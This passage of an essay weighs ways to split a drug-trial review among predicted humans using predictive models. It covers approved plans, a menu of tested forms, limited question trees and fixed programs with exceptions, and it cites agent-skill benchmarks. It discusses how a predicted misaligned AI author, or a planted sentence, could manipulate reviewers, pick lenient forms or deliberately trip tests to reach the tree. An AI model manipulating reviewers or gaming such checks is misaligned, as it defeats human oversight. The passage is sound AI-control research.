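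Hubinger and colleagues suggest something similar for alignment research. A designer could ask the predictor how to use predictors safely, or for promising ways to divide the research, instead of asking for a solution. They consider advice on using predictors a milder request because people are more likely to make progress on giving it than to solve alignment, which makes a human author more plausible. They mention dividing the research as a similar option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would produce a promising division one time in 100 and a full solution one time in 100,000. If the prior odds of an AI author are one in a million, they rise to one in 10,000 for the division and one in ten for the solution.

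The request is still unsafe unless the designer has reason to believe that the predicted author is human. The predicted researchers might also conclude that they don't know what to do. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a careful developer could waste its lead over competitors finding this out. They add that the model is more likely to predict that people succeed if more people work on the problem now. By the same reasoning, publishing good ways to divide alignment research into tasks would make it safer to ask the model for more of them.

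For the drug trial, asking for a plan isn't much milder than asking for the review, because a competent reviewer could write either. The benefit comes mainly from the approval step, where real people see every question before it can misdirect anyone. Because they copy the questions out themselves, only the merge page has to contain model-written text.

It is uncertain how many flaws trial reviewers would catch. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking a repair. The assistant's plan was flawed in half of the tasks, and about half of the participants could edit it. Across all participants, trust in a plan matched its quality only 50% of the time, though this measure was strict, since trusting a plan with one wrong detail counted as a mistake. The assistant carried out 52% of the tasks correctly,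 and taking part in planning made the work more demanding and frustrating. Experienced trial reviewers should do better on their own forms, but they could easily approve the plan that gives each of nine hospitals to a different reader, because nothing about it looks wrong.

Approval is also weak protection against a misaligned author. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that merely reading a malign superintelligence's writing is fatal, in which case reviewing it would be fatal too.

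Anthropic sells a system with much the same structure, except that the planner is an AI assistant rather than a predicted human. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains that its model Claude can now write a program that coordinates many AI agents on one job. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, users can read the program before approving it but can't give it new input during the run. Some settings skip the approval. Anthropic's documentation doesn't measure whether approval improves the plans.

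This arrangement can use an idea the designer never had, but it can't follow up a surprise during the run. Anthropic advises users who want to approve work between stages to make each stage a separate program. A trial designer could do the same, with real reviewers reading the first answers and approving a second form. That would recover much of the tree's flexibility but take more of the reviewers' time. Software could do part of the checking. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a tool that inspects how the steps of an AI workflow connect before anyone runs it. Such a tool might find a faulty connection between two steps, but it wouldn't detect a missing question about the registry.

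### A menu of tested splits

If reviewers keep approving similar plans, the designer can save them as forms. Suppose there are 20 forms, each tested on trials with known answers. One is for ordinary drug trials, another for trials that ended early, and another for trials whose report and registry entry differ. A predicted human reads the file and picks a form, and the program runs it unchanged.

Choosing the right form is a normal part of a reviewer's job, and the designer can show every page to real reviewers in advance. One choice among 20 conveys at most 4.3 bits, far too little for an attacker to pass an argument to the next person. The planted sentence might persuade the predicted human to pick the most lenient form, so the designer has to make sure that even that form is adequate. Flaws that none of the 20 forms covers will still get through.

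The closest tests involve "skills", which are written procedures that an AI agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. Procedures written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains ranging from 9.7 percentage points in mathematics to 28.8 in natural science. The paper also tested three of the combinations with procedures that the agent wrote for itself before starting. The agent then did 8 to 12 points worse than with no procedures, partly because some of what it wrote was confidently wrong.

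Procedures written by a model seem to need testing to be useful. In *Skill∞* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the agent scored 60.7% with automatically optimised procedures, 56.4% with procedures written by people, 45.5% with none, and 42.9% with untested procedures it wrote itself. A designer could probably use a model to improve the forms between runs, with the same precautions about wording as for any automatic revision.

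Choosing from the menu is harder than it sounds. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 progressively less help on 84 of the tasks:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The right procedures, with orders to open them | 55.4% |
| The right procedures, to open if it chose | 51.2% |
| The right procedures mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
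| A library of 34,000, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| The same library without the right ones | 38.4% |
| No procedures | 35.4% |

When the library also contained irrelevant procedures, Claude opened all the right ones in only 31% of runs. Two weaker models did slightly worse with a library that lacked the right procedures than with no procedures at all. Li and colleagues, however, concluded that finding the right procedure usually isn't the main problem. They tested different models and counted a search as successful if the agent opened at least one relevant procedure, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

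The two teams also disagree about how much the human-written procedures give away the answers. Liu and colleagues describe one set as almost a step-by-step solution, whereas Li and colleagues say they rejected procedures that leaked solutions. If Liu and colleagues are right, a form written for drug trials in general would help less than these figures suggest. The agents could also ignore the procedures they opened, while a program would have to follow the form, so the results are better evidence about choosing a form than about running one. They support using a short menu of forms with clearly different purposes.

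Designers can extend a menu by letting the planner combine its entries. *DyFlow* (2025) offers 11 templates, including "review solution", "refine answer" and a general-purpose one for anything else. The ten templates that don't end the run can form 100,000 different five-step sequences, too many for anyone to inspect. The planner also writes the detailed instructions for each step, which gives it much of the freedom of an ordinary tree.

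### Free splits within limits

A designer who can't list good splits can still restrict the ones people make. Hugh reads the trial file and chooses his own questions, but the code counts levels, limits him to 20 questions, and accepts only questions that fit a printed form. The form might allow "In the [document], what is the [item]?" and "According to the [document], when did [event] happen?", with at most five words in each gap.

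Hugh can still find the switched outcome. He asks for the main outcome in the registry entry and in the report, sees that they differ, and then asks when the entry changed and when the researchers first saw their results. No designer had to think of these questions. The planted sentence is too long to fit in a gap, so Hugh can't pass it on in a question. But he has read it, and it may still persuade him to spend all 20 questions on symptom scores. He also can't ask a colleague whether the switch matters, because that question doesn't fit the form.

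The budget limits how much work one bad decision can spoil. In the 40-person tree, a failure just below the top could misdirect 12 other people. If each branch may use only five of the 20 questions, the same failure could misdirect at most five. The person at the top can still waste the whole budget. Ought points out that in recursive schemes, people can reduce their own responsibility by passing most of the task on, but they may pass it on badly. One remedy it proposes is to keep every workspace open after its first answer so that later people can improve it, but in a pipeline of predicted humans that would put more model-written text on each page.

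If the page doesn't mention the required format and the code discards Hugh's questions until one fits, the designer is selecting for questions people rarely write. Suppose one human question in 1,000 would fit, while a manipulative AI would always make its question fit. If the prior odds that the AI wrote the question are one in a million, the odds for an accepted question are one in 1,000. Printing the format on the page solves most of this problem, because people usually follow the forms they fill in. The code should also give up after a few failures. Anthropic's workflow system, for instance, allows five attempts at producing an answer in the required format.

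Limits like these are common in commercial systems, where they mainly control cost. Anthropic's system allows at most 1,000 agents in a run. If each step in a 1,000-step pipeline had the earlier risk of 3.3 in a million, the total chance of an AI author would be about 0.3%. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a default that lets an agent start others but doesn't let those start more, and warns that allowing more levels can lead to repeated, costly delegation. Under the same limit, the colleague who discovers the switched outcome couldn't ask anyone about its timing, but could report the switch to Hugh, who could ask.

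Neither company documents a test of whether the limits improve answers. In the experiments on recursive language models, three levels of recursion helped GPT-5 but hurt Qwen3-Coder, though on different tests. This suggests choosing the depth limit by testing different limits on the predictor in use. The experiments don't show how a question format affects accuracy or the chance of predicting an AI author.

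### A fixed program with an exception

Most trials may not need a human to choose the split. The designer can run the fixed program on every trial and start a human-chosen tree only when a stated test fails. For example, the code might start one if two readers of the same page report different dropout numbers, or if a reader ticks a box marked "Something else needs attention". The tree's first page then looks like an ordinary referral to a senior reviewer.

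Of the 1,000 trials from before, 50 switched their main outcome. Suppose the tests flag 30 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. The program uses 5,000 steps on all the trials, and full 25-step trees for the 125 flagged ones use another 3,125. Running the tree on every trial would take up to 25,000 steps. If the tree finds the switch half the time, it catches 15 of the 50, compared with 25 when every trial goes through the tree and none with the original four questions alone. The tree should find more than half if the referral includes the reason the trial was flagged.

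The result depends heavily on the tests. Comparing dropout numbers won't reveal a switched outcome, because honest readers will agree about the dropouts. If the tests flag switched trials no more often than sound ones, only five of the 50 reach the tree, and it finds two or three. The designer has to anticipate what an unexpected flaw will look like, which is easier than anticipating the flaw itself but still not easy. Also sending the tree a random sample of the trials that pass the tests would help to reveal what the tests miss.

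If the company is an attacker, it can now either write a report that passes every test, or deliberately fail one to reach the tree and try to mislead the predicted humans in it. If it does reach the tree, the harm can spread as far as in any other tree. A failed test may also mean that one of the readers was a predicted AI, so the code should give the tree the original file and leave out the disputed answers.

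*ProofGap* (2026) describes a built system with a similar exception. A language model tries to fill gaps in mathematical proofs, while ordinary code sets its budget and checks each attempt. If the same failure keeps recurring or the budget runs out, the code switches from quick attempts to a deeper search. The code accepts a result only after replaying the complete proof and checking its meaning, whereas a trial review could pass all of its tests and still be wrong.

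The customer-service system in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) responds to difficulty in the opposite way, by moving some conversations from the standard workflow to a more controlled one. There, the agent clears up conflicts with the customer and checks each change to the company's records before making it. A trial designer could similarly send the 125 flagged trials to real reviewers. No predicted human would then choose a split, and the real reviewers would have only an eighth of the work.

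None of the four arrangements appears to have been tested with predicted humans. The menu has the best indirect evidence, since the skills experiments compare the same agents with and without tested procedures. For approved plans, there is evidence about how well people judge an assistant's plan, but it comes from everyday tasks very different from trial review. Designs similar to the limited tree and the fixed program with an exception already work in software, but the accuracy of a question format or a referral test in a trial review is still a guess. A designer could measure both easily by hiding known flaws in old trial reports and counting how many each version finds. Measuring how often the predictor forecasts an AI author would be much harder, because a misaligned author might write a good review.
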